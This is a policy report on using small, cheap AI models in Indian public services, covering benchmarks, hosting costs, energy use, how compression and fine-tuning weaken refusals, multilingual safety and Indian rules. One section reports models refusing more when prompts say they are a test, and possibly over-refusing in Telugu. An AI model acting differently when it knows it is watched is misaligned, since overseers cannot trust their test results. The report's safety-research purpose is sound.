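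Sarvam-30B and Gemma 4 26B are both mixtures of experts, so they make the fairest comparison, and Gemma scores higher in every row. Gemma also scores higher than Sarvam-105B in every row except the last, which is chat. This supports the case for frugal AI, because a model that runs on old hardware can do well in Indian languages, but it weakens the case that such a model has to be Indian. Sarvam-105B's lead in chat is fairly convincing because the judge was a Google model, which might be expected to favour Google's own Gemma. However, Sarvam-105B's developer uses that chat test to present the model.

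The test translations are another weakness. Native speakers checked a fifth of the translated questions that the automatic system had approved and found only 73% of that sample valid. The team corrected the errors the reviewers found, but nobody reviewed the other four fifths.

The widest gaps are in factual knowledge. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,471 short questions about India, drawn from textbooks and exam guides, each with one correct answer of one to five words. Another model marked the replies. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87% right, Gemma 4 31B 62%, Sarvam-30B 49% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 35%. On questions about law, Llama got 29% and Gemini 90%. Gemini helped generate the questions, which probably inflates its lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, another commercial model, scored only 60%.

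Gemma got 67% right in Hindi and 57% in Tamil, while Sarvam-30B got 39% and 33%. Gemma scored higher in Hindi than in English, which would have been unusual a year earlier. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 29 models on questions from government and professional exams and found that models did better in English than in Hindi in every subject.

Jain and colleagues tested the models without letting them retrieve documents. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting a small model answer from memory, but weaker evidence against using one with a good search system. Even with search, a model still has to reason and follow instructions, and Sarvam-30B's score of 45.5% on instructions would be a serious problem in a service with fixed procedures.

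Some results favour models trained for India. In the IT ministry's *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M tied with Google's slightly larger Gemma 2 27B on an overall index and beat models with 32 billion parameters on cultural knowledge. For the least-resourced languages, a larger model may not be enough. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, including Dogri, Santali and Bodo. The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.5, averaged 58%, and GPT-5 averaged 45%.

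### Results from public services

Working services usually report how much they are used, not how often their answers are correct. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) reports that the assistant of IRCTC, the state railway's booking company, handles millions of queries a day, but cites no source for this. Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot for farmers, answers questions about PM-KISAN, which pays landholding farmers ₹6,000 a year. By 2025, the agriculture ministry reported that the chatbot had answered more than 9.5 million queries in 11 regional languages, at about 20,000 a day. That total counts every answered query, even if the answer was useless or the farmer was repeating an earlier question.

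The courts use AI more narrowly, for translation. The Supreme Court has used software called SUVAS since 2019, and by late 2024 it had published more than 36,000 judgments in Hindi. Human translators check the output, which makes the arrangement fairly safe. The number of judgments does not measure how much of the translators' time the software saves, which would be the useful comparison with earlier practice.

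In *ASHABot* (2025), Pragnya Ramjee, Mehak Chhokar and colleagues studied a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers. The workers asked it basic or sensitive questions that they hesitated to ask their supervisors, and they trusted its answers. When it could not answer, it passed the question to the supervisors, who worried about the extra work. The study relied on interviews and usage logs and did not measure whether patients received better care. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the study is evidence for AI advice with human support, not for small models.

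There is a much stronger comparison for chest X-ray software, which is tiny next to a language model. Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues tested five commercial programs, including one from the Mumbai company Qure.ai, on X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. In their 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, all five detected tuberculosis better than the local radiologists. The programs could halve the number of follow-up laboratory tests while still catching more than 90% of cases. However, few questions to a welfare office resemble this task, which has one input, a yes-or-no answer and a laboratory test to check it.

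Advice is harder to evaluate, but researchers can do it. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues gave monsoon forecasts to farmers in randomly chosen villages in Telangana, and found that farmers whose forecast was worse than they expected planted less land. A state could test a chatbot in the same way, by introducing it in some districts first and comparing crop losses or rejected claims there with those in the rest.

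### How quickly the comparisons date

Comparisons between Indian models and Gemma go out of date quickly. Sarvam-M's tie with Gemma 2 was published in July 2026, when Gemma 2 was already two years old. A month later, Jain and colleagues reported that Sarvam-30B lost to Gemma 4 by a much wider margin. Comparisons with frontier models go out of date just as fast. The strongest model in the August test was Gemini 2.5 Flash. By October, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat were using Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, though none of the ten models they tested was closed. New Indian models also keep arriving. The government released two in early November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026).

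The difference between kinds of task is likely to outlast any ranking of models. A public body can reasonably start with a small specialist model for transcription or sentence translation in the major languages. For advice, it should start with a strong general model, which may also be cheap to run, and switch to a smaller one only if that does as well on real questions from the people it serves. A platform that AI4Bharat and the media company Josh Talks launched in August could help with such tests. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) lists speech, document processing and Indian legal reasoning among the skills the platform covers. But AI4Bharat also builds some of the models that officials would want to compare, so officials should keep their own recordings and questions that no developer has seen.

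## When does a small model save money and energy?

A department that runs its own small model pays for the computer even when no one is using it, while a department that buys answers from a large model pays only for the answers. Running a small model therefore saves money only if enough people use it. Whether it saves energy depends on how busy the computer is and how much text the model generates.

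### The break-even volume

Suppose a state government runs a helpline that answers farmers' questions by text. It can buy each answer from a large model at a price *a*, or host a small model at a fixed cost *F* a month plus a running cost *v* per question. For *N* questions a month, buying costs *aN* and hosting costs *F* + *vN*. The two are equal at

*N* = *F* / (*a* − *v*)

and hosting is cheaper above that volume. If *a* is no higher than *v*, hosting never pays.

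Suppose one GPU is rented for all 730 hours of the month. The rent includes electricity, so *v* is close to zero. If we assume for now that *a* is ₹0.50, then at the IndiaAI Mission's average rate of ₹65 an hour, *F* is ₹47,450 and *N* is about 95,000 questions a month. At ₹300 an hour, *F* is ₹219,000 and *N* is 438,000.

Both rents are realistic. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists an Nvidia L40S, which can run small and medium models, at a subsidised ₹67.50 an hour. On the open market, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is ₹255 to ₹328 at the exchange rate of 92.97 in Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026). Requests for subsidised computing are approved automatically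 if they are for under 5,000 GPU-hours, but a committee reviews larger ones, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Running one GPU all year takes 8,760 GPU-hours, so a request for that much would need committee review.

The assumed price needs more care, because companies charge by the token. The table assumes 1,500 tokens for the instructions, the question and three retrieved passages, and 300 for the answer. It uses November 2026 prices per million input and output tokens from Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks them on a blog. It leaves out any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

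| Model that supplies the answers | Price, input / output | Cost per question (*a*) | Break-even at ₹65 an hour | Break-even at ₹300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | ₹2.23 | 21,000 | 98,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (price set for 1 December) | $4 / $20 | ₹1.12 | 43,000 | 196,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | ₹0.56 | 85,000 | 393,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | ₹0.28 | 170,000 | 785,000 |
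| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | ₹0.028 | 1.7 million | 7.9 million |

The assumed ₹0.50 is close to the price of Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work. Kisan e-Mitra, the government's chatbot for farmers, handles about 600,000 questions a month, which is above Sol's break-even volume at either rent. A district office with 10,000 questions a month would spend less by buying answers, even from the most expensive models in the table.

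The break-even point also depends on the language. Odia took about three times as many tokens as Hindi on GPT-4o's tokeniser. If newer models are similar, an Odia helpline would pay nearly three times as much per question as a Hindi one, and hosting a model would pay off at a little over a third of the volume.

### Buying answers from a small model

The department's third option, in the last row of the table, is to buy answers from a small model that someone else hosts. At Kisan e-Mitra's volume this would cost about ₹17,000 a month, compared with ₹335,000 for Sol and ₹47,450 for a subsidised GPU. Hosting the model itself would be cheaper for the department only above 1.7 million questions a month. At that volume it might need a second GPU for busy hours, which would double *F* and raise the break-even point further.

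Suppliers can charge so little partly because thousands of customers share their GPUs, so the chips are rarely idle. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait, such as sorting the previous day's complaints. It charges 10% extra to process data in a chosen region, where that service is available. Their makers call these models "small" but don't publish their parameter counts.

At these prices, most departments would struggle to justify hosting a model on cost alone. They might still choose to pay more to keep farmers' data on their own machines, work offline or avoid depending on a foreign company.

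### What the formula leaves out

Orange lists nine kinds of cost over the life of an AI system, including data, compliance, maintenance and user support. It points out that fine-tuning an existing model reduces only one of them, the cost of training. Several of these costs are higher for a department that hosts its own model.

Staff costs alone can make hosting more expensive than Sol. At 200,000 questions a month, Sol would cost about ₹112,000 and the subsidised GPU ₹47,450, so hosting would save about ₹64,000 if it needed no extra staff. If it requires one more engineer, at an assumed ₹100,000 a month, hosting costs ₹147,450, and the break-even volume rises from 85,000 to 264,000 questions a month.

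A helpline that is open ten hours a day could switch its GPU off for the other fourteen and pay about ₹19,800 a month, as long as it can get one again every morning. But a service that must not fail has to pay for a second GPU on standby, and so does one that gets most of its questions on the day a subsidy is paid.

Fine-tuning and testing are occasional costs, so the department has to spread them over the months between rounds. If it tests 500 questions in each of ten languages and pays people ₹50 to check each answer, one round costs ₹250,000. Repeating the round every six months, after each update, adds about ₹42,000 a month, nearly as much as the GPU. A careful buyer of answers would run the same tests, so testing raises the cost of both options. Buyers also have to adapt when a supplier changes its products. OpenAI, for example, is closing its fine-tuning service, and customers' existing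 fine-tuned models will work only until it retires the base models.

Wrong answers can matter more than all of these. If the small model gets an extra share *d* of questions wrong, and each wrong answer costs *w* to put right, the formula becomes

*N* = *F* / (*a* − *v* − *dw*)

If a wrong answer takes seven minutes of a staff member's time at ₹170 an hour, it costs the department about ₹20. Sol costs ₹0.56 per answer, so a small model that is 2.8 percentage points less accurate would save no money at any volume. In Jain and colleagues' test of facts about India, the best small open model scored 25 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, although a good search system would narrow the gap. The ₹20 covers only the department's time, and a farmer who misses a ₹6,000 payment because of a wrong answer loses far more. The same arithmetic applies to small models hosted by a supplier, so a department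 should compare accuracy before it compares prices.

### When prices change

Falling prices for large models weaken the financial case for hosting, because halving *a* doubles the break-even volume. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% in July, under pressure from Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). That model's successor is cheaper still. Prices for the most capable models are falling more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price one-fifth lower than the previous version's.

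Renting lets a department change its mind the next month, whereas the savings from buying hardware depend on future prices. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model at $15,000, or ₹1.39 million. Its capacity is about 120 million tokens a month, which implies about 176 hours of use, or eight hours on each of 22 working days. That is enough for 400,000 answers of 300 tokens each. The same answers from Sol would cost ₹223,000 a month, so the hardware would pay for itself in just over six months, before electricity and staff. If one of the cheapest hosted models were good enough, at ₹11,000 a month, recovering the hardware cost would take more than ten years.

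Prices can also rise. Google scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent for an H100 had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour. A higher rent raises *F*, so hosting can become less attractive even if token prices stay the same.

### Long reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for the reasoning tokens too. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that open-weight models wrote an average of 717 tokens in ordinary conversation and 6,988 when they reasoned through problems. If a model at Luna's price wrote 6,988 tokens per question, the cost would rise from ₹0.028 to ₹0.34, more than the cost of a direct answer from Terra. At around 12,000 tokens, it would cost as much as a direct answer from Sol.

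For this reason, Willison argues that it no longer makes much sense to compare prices per token, and he prefers to compare the cost of a whole task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that a task cost about $0.04 with Claude Haiku 5.5 at a low reasoning setting and $0.25 at a very high one. Running the firm's whole set of tests cost $1,336 with Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small model, about 44% less than the $2,407 it cost with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its launch price.

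### Energy per answer

Chung and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 generative models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. They calculated the energy used per token produced while the GPU was handling as many requests as it could. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) instead used EcoLogits to estimate the energy use of 39 models on German public-sector tasks from each model's size and the length of its output.

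| Model and task | Method | Watt-hours per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation | Metered | 0.026 |
| Qwen 3 32B, problems with reasoning | Metered | 0.61 |
| Average language model, conversation | Metered | 0.05 |
| Average language model, problems with reasoning | Metered | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, answering from a document | Estimated | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large 2.1, answering from a document | Estimated | 1.9 |
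| GPT-4o Mini, summarising | Estimated | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B), summarising | Estimated | 58 |

The two sets of figures are not comparable because their tasks and methods differ, which is why the estimate for a 9-billion-parameter model is nine times the measurement for one with 32 billion. Within the German results, smaller models save a lot of energy. Mistral Large 3 used 27 times as much energy as GPT-4o Mini to summarise a document and scored only 0.01 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. However, GPT-4o Mini's energy figure is partly a guess because OpenAI does not disclose the model's size.

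Reasoning can cancel a small model's energy savings. The same Qwen model used 23 times as much energy per answer with reasoning as without it. It wrote 11 times as many tokens, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy because long outputs fill the GPU's memory, leaving room for fewer simultaneous requests. A small model that uses a tenth of a large one's energy per token but writes twelve times as many tokens uses 20% more energy. Dalerci and colleagues estimate that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which reasons, used 14 times as much energy as the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which does not. Reasoning made up 89% of Qwen3's output.

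A larger model generally needs more energy for the same output, but models write outputs of very different lengths, and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters. This probably explains why two studies reached different results. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy use rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, metered 86 models on seven benchmarks and found that parameter count predicted energy use poorly. In one of their comparisons, a 30-billion-parameter Granite model with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Gemma 4 26B with reasoning off, and scored slightly lower. Across 44 pairs, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. It usually raised scores, but lowered them in eight pairs.

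These measurements come from busy GPUs, but a state helpline's GPU would rarely be busy. At 600,000 questions a month and six seconds per answer, it would handle between one and two questions at a time on average. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. They also found that 8-bit models, which save energy on a busy GPU, typically used 30% more energy than 16-bit ones when the GPU handled only 8 to 16 requests at once.

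Hosting a small model could use more energy than buying answers from a larger one. At the average in the table, 600,000 conversational answers would take about 31 kilowatt-hours on shared, busy GPUs. A GPU that draws an assumed 80 watts while idle would use 58 kilowatt-hours a month even if it handled no requests. The comparison covers only open-weight models because the makers of closed frontier models publish too little to include them.

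Saving energy also saves little money. For the same amount of work, Yang and Armour put the price of the GPUs at $24,000 to $34,000 and their electricity at $500 to $1,700 a year. For simple classification tasks, the largest energy saving may come from not using a language model. Orange cites a 2024 master's thesis in which an older statistical method judged the sentiment of texts about as well as large language models, or better, while using several orders of magnitude less energy.

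### Does cheaper AI lead to more use?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The same rebound effect could occur with AI. Its size depends on the elasticity of use, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If price and energy fall together and *ε* is constant, total energy use changes in proportion to

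*e*^(1 − *ε*)

where *e* is the energy per answer. Efficiency therefore increases total use only if *ε* is above 1.

The evidence from other technologies is mixed. Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded in a 2009 review that, for household heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries, extra use probably cancels less than 30% of the energy saved. Lighting is the classic counterexample. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found in 2006 that light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that average use per person was 6,500 times as high. Incomes also rose about fifteenfold, so cheaper light explains only part of the increase.

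Demand for AI may be more like demand for lighting than for heating, since people want only so much warmth, but software can query models without limit. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI expected its price cuts to make large-scale document analysis economical to run widely. Shaastra reported in August that the cost of running AI at scale had not fallen with token prices. Both are consistent with a strong rebound, but neither isolates its effect, because models also became more useful over the same period.

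Callers to a free public helpline would not notice if answers became cheaper to provide, so a rebound in use would come through the department's budget. If the cost and energy of each answer fell to a tenth and officials spent the whole saving on more answers, the helpline would give ten times as many answers and use about the same total energy. That extra use would be the aim of the programme if the new answers went to districts and languages that had no such service.

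This reply is convincing for text. If all 1.5 billion people in India asked one question a day, the answers would take about 28 gigawatt-hours a year at the average for conversational answers. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that total energy is about 1.7 times what the chips use, which raises the figure to 48 gigawatt-hours, or 0.5% of what India's data centres use now. With long reasoning, the same questions would take about 1.2 terawatt-hours, or 13%. Video would use far more energy, since Chung and colleagues found that generating one clip used as much as 140 to 6,300 conversational answers. Officials should question the extra energy used for longer reasoning and richer media for people they already serve, rather than the energy used when more farmers ask questions.

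## Does a frugal system stay safe, fair and accountable?

The proposal's full name, the Responsible Frugal AI Framework, joins two aims that can conflict. A department that wants a cheap system can save on computing, but it can also save on the testing, supervision and appeals that protect the people who use it. Frugality does help with responsibility in some ways, mostly by keeping a system narrow and open to inspection, while having fewer parameters adds little.

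### How frugality can help

If a pension assistant handles only six schemes, a tester can write questions about every condition of each scheme, then repeat them with different surnames. Indian surnames often indicate caste or religion, so an answer that changes with the surname may be a sign of discrimination. Nobody could test a general chatbot this thoroughly. The advantage shrinks if the pension assistant accepts free text, because people can then ask it anything.

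Running a model on a department's own computers keeps applicants' income certificates, disability records and bank details there. Fewer companies can then leak or misuse them. But the department has to secure those computers itself, and a district office may be worse at that than a large cloud company.

With an open-weight model, the department can keep the exact version that gave a disputed answer and run it again. The supplier of a closed model can retire that version before anyone investigates. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from each of two small models and got identical text every time, with the software set to pick the most likely token at each step. Repeating an answer doesn't explain it, though, because nobody can read the reason for it in billions of parameters. A large open-weight model is also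 as repeatable as a small one.

### What compression does to safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. They usually test the full-precision model, but the version on a phone or a cheap server is often a 4-bit copy that someone else made. Refusals matter more for a health service than for a pension helpline, and testing them can reveal changes in behaviour that accuracy tests miss.

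In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Kadadekar compared text quality and safety across 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A department that checked only text quality would have approved even the worst case, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B compressed with Frantar and colleagues' GPTQ method.

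Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found smaller changes in both directions. In one test, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of harmful requests, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. The copy also refused more harmless requests with similar wording, so the drop did not reflect better judgement. In a different test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of its replies, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change.

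The two studies even disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kaya found more refusals at 4 bits, but Kadadekar found that two other 4-bit copies refused 21 to 23 points fewer harmful requests. The studies used different requests and different rounding, and Kaya's main experiment suggests that the rounding matters. When Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size, refusals hardly changed on average. The shift came from the particular pattern of rounding, so it can't be predicted from the number of bits or the model's general quality.

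Both studies suggest that some formats are fairly safe. Q4_K_M, one of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats, didn't change either of the two models Kaya tested it on, and it changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models. The 8-bit copies also stayed close to the originals, and may be worth the extra memory for a health service.

Bias is harder to detect. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested compressed copies of Qwen3.6 27B, which still refused about 98% of harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of multiple-choice questions. But when the same copies answered open-ended questions, an independent AI judge from another company rated 24% to 27% of the answers as containing a stereotype. It is unclear whether compression caused this, because the rate was roughly flat as the model shrank from 4 bits to 1. Another judge's ratings were much lower but rose from 4% to 8%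 over the same range. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantisation increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxic language.

The firmer lesson from Ferrara's work is that multiple-choice tests can miss bias in the kind of text people read. None of the eight languages in the study was Indian.

### What retraining does

Distillation and fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even if the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small ones with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using ordinary instructions and answers. On one safety test, Google's Gemma 2 2B complied with 16% of harmful requests before distillation and 51% afterwards. When the training text was formatted differently, it complied with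 19% after distillation.

The safer format, however, raised Gemma's score for following instructions only from 22.4 to 23.6, while the first format raised it to 30.2. A developer who looks only at usefulness would choose the first format and probably not notice the damage to safety.

Studies disagree on how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to health, law and finance. In the two that already had safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 points on average and by 10.3 at most. Gemma 2 2B also lost about 6 points on a test of truthfulness after training on health or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after training on law or finance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 33% to 38%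 of harmful requests after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, which were also part of Paramkusham's health data. The two studies used different models and safety tests, and either difference could explain the gap.

Errors in safety tests can be as large as the effects they measure. Paramkusham's scoring program identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't", but at first it did not recognise curly apostrophes, so it counted many refusals as harmful answers and inflated one model's failure rate several times over. Adding general safety examples to the training data raised harmful compliance by 9.6 points on average.

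A team that distils, fine-tunes and then compresses a model has to test it after the last step, because each step can invalidate earlier test results. Fifty public services, each with its own model in two compressed formats, would have 100 versions to test. If one round of checks in ten languages costs ₹250,000 per version, as in the earlier estimate for a helpline, two rounds a year would cost ₹50 million. One shared model would need fewer safety tests, although someone would still have to check its accuracy for each service.

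The sum is only about 0.05% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, so India could afford it. People who can judge answers about pension law in Santali or Dogri are harder to find. The common test sets and model registry that Ravindran and Narayanan proposed in 2025 would let departments share that work.

### Safety and bias in Indian languages

Safeguards that work in English can be weaker in Indian languages, but this varies by model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares how often four models refused harmful requests. The first four columns give refusal rates, in per cent, when the prompt suggested real use. The last column gives the Tamil rate when the prompt stated that it was a test.

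| Model | English | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu | Tamil, stated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | 74.9 | 91.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Sarvam-M (24B) | 82.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 88.4 |

Sarvam-M, the smallest of the four and the only Indian one, was the most consistent across languages. Its refusal rate for harmful requests in Tamil was 21 percentage points higher than that of a Qwen model three times its size. This is good evidence that training for Indian languages can matter more than size. Gemma refused more in Telugu than in English, which may mean it is safer in Telugu or that it refuses too much.

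The last column shows that all four models refused more often, in every language, when the request was recognizable as a test. Qwen3 looked equally safe in Tamil and English under test conditions, but in apparent real use its refusal rate was 16 points lower in Tamil. Officials who approve such systems should therefore test them with requests that look like ordinary use.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics in 12 Indian languages. Safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means the same verdict in all twelve, matching the usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would be enough to produce this figure. That is less alarming than 12.8% suggests, but the service would still be poor because it would be wrong for about one speaker in six.

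A low bias score in a smaller language may not mean that a model is fair. *AmchiBias* (2026) uses pairs of sentences about groups in Goa, one stereotypical and one not, and measures how often a model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference. On caste, five language models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% in English, and three of those scores were statistically significant. In Konkani, three of the models scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. One suggested reason is that Konkani speakers have their own words for castes, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which the models may have barely learned. If so, a model that learns more Konkani could become more biased in it.

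India now has several bias tests of its own, including the multilingual *BharatBBQ* (2025). *IndiCASA* (2025) scores open-ended text for bias about caste, religion, gender, disability and class, and works on both open and closed models. *IndiCASA* is probably the stereotype dataset that CeRAI launched in October 2025. If so, CeRAI, one of the two bodies behind the frugal proposal, already has a tool for checking the "responsible" half of it.

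A shared safety filter could also reduce each department's work. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter, trained on Indian-language examples, that blocked none of the harmless but sensitive requests in a standard test. The paper also reports tests in six languages that were missing from the filter's training, including Dogri and Konkani. Such a filter can catch hateful or dangerous text, but it can't detect that a polite answer about a pension is wrong.

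### Do legal duties depend on size or use?

None of the three relevant sets of Indian rules has a threshold based on a model's size. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The India AI Governance Guidelines are the broadest. The IT ministry published them in November 2025, though IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) dates them to February 2026, the month of the India–AI Impact Summit. Their seven principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The last principle encourages smaller, resource-efficient models. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they recommend using existing laws for now instead of passing a general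 AI act. They also recommend that responsibility depend on each organisation's role, the risk of the use and the care the organisation took.

Ravindran heads both bodies behind the frugal proposal and also chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, so the fit between the two documents adds little independent support to either.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is binding, but it takes effect in stages. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, the new Data Protection Board came first, and most duties on organisations begin in May 2027. A department that uses personal data to make a decision about someone will then have to make sure the data are complete, accurate and consistent. It remains responsible even if a contractor processes the data.

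The Act gives applicants no right to an explanation or to human review of an automated decision. The right to correct data applies where people consented to its use, but the state can often use data to provide benefits without fresh consent, so applicants may not have that right. The Board can fine organisations up to ₹2.5 billion, but the money goes to the government.

An organisation's duties under the Act depend on what data it handles and how it uses that data. The government can designate it a "significant data fiduciary", partly because of how much personal data it handles and how sensitive that data is. The organisation must then check that its algorithms do not threaten people's rights. An organisation that uses a 2-billion-parameter model to process 50 million pension records could therefore have heavier duties than one that uses a far larger model to answer general questions about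 crops.

The most detailed rules so far are a draft that covers only the telecom industry. On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed that companies classify each AI system as high, medium or low risk. According to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), the classification would depend on a system's importance to the network, its financial and operational effects, and its possible effects on consumers. A designated officer would have to approve each system before use, and the company would be responsible for the results even if it had bought the system from a supplier. Companies would also keep separate databases of AI incidents and harm to users.

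The draft is not binding. Comments closed on 27 November, and TRAI has set no date for a decision. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* points out that companies would have to report serious incidents, but TRAI has not yet defined which incidents are serious or set a deadline for reporting them. There is also no estimate of the cost. Each system would need its own approval, so a company with thirty small models would have to complete the process thirty times.

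Kumar (2026), *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, gives a system that manages network traffic as its example of high risk, while a chatbot for routine customer questions may count as lower risk. That is sensible for a phone company, but a welfare department that copied the approach would have to consider that a routine question about eligibility can decide whether someone has enough to eat.

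### One wrong refusal

Suppose a woman of 62 in rural Odisha asks a government chatbot about the central old-age pension. The government lowered the minimum age from 65 to 60 in 2011, but the chatbot's search system finds an older circular, and its small model tells her she is too young. A larger model might have retained the newer rule from training and detected the conflict.

If the chatbot wrongly tells people that they do not qualify for the pension, probably nobody would notice the mistake. They tend to go home, and the department records one more answered question. A rise in such errors could even look like a fall in demand for the pension. A clerk finds the opposite error when people who were wrongly told that they qualify apply.

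Officials could detect wrongful refusals cheaply by checking a random sample each month. Suppose 10,000 eligible people ask in a month and the chatbot wrongly turns away 2% of them, or 200, while correctly turning away 3,800 ineligible people. Then 5% of its 4,000 refusals are wrong. A random sample of 100 refusals would contain five errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. At ₹50 a check, this would cost ₹5,000 a month. But if Santali speakers received only one in fifty refusals, the sample would include about two of theirs, too few to estimate their error rate, so languages with fewer users need separate samples.

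The department should answer for the mistake, since it chose the system and runs the service. The guidelines, the data law and the telecom draft all place responsibility mainly on the organisation that uses a system. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. That ruling does not bind Indian courts. In practice, the department might blame the contractor who compressed the model, and the contractor might blame the company that fine-tuned it or the foreign developer who trained it. A contract can settle this by naming who tests the final version.

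However, none of the three sets of rules helps the woman much. The guidelines are voluntary, and the telecom draft does not cover welfare offices. Even when the data law's main duties apply, its accuracy rule concerns personal data. The chatbot had her age right but got the pension rule wrong, and the pension rule is not personal data.

General administrative law gives her more recourse. The Right to Information Act of 2005 requires public bodies to give people reasons for administrative decisions that affect them. She can also complain through the government's online grievance portal or, at much greater expense, go to the state's High Court. These routes help only if she suspects an error. The department could also argue that it never made a decision, because she only asked a question and didn't apply.

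Such errors can last a long time, as they did in Telangana. The state used Samagra Vedika, a system that links records from different departments, to help decide which households should lose their subsidised-food cards. In *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi described a rickshaw puller's family that lost its card because the system had confused him with a car owner. After the Supreme Court ordered a review, officials found that at least 7.5% of the cancelled cards they rechecked belonged to eligible households. Samagra Vedika was not a language model, but its errors also affected people who had no other supplier.

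TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, has asked telecom companies to plan for such mistakes. One of his questions, reported in The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), is whether a company can quickly override a wrong automated decision. In the pension example, the department would have to correct the circular and then contact everyone who had received the same wrong answer. To do that, it would need a log of answers with contact details, which is sensitive data it must protect.

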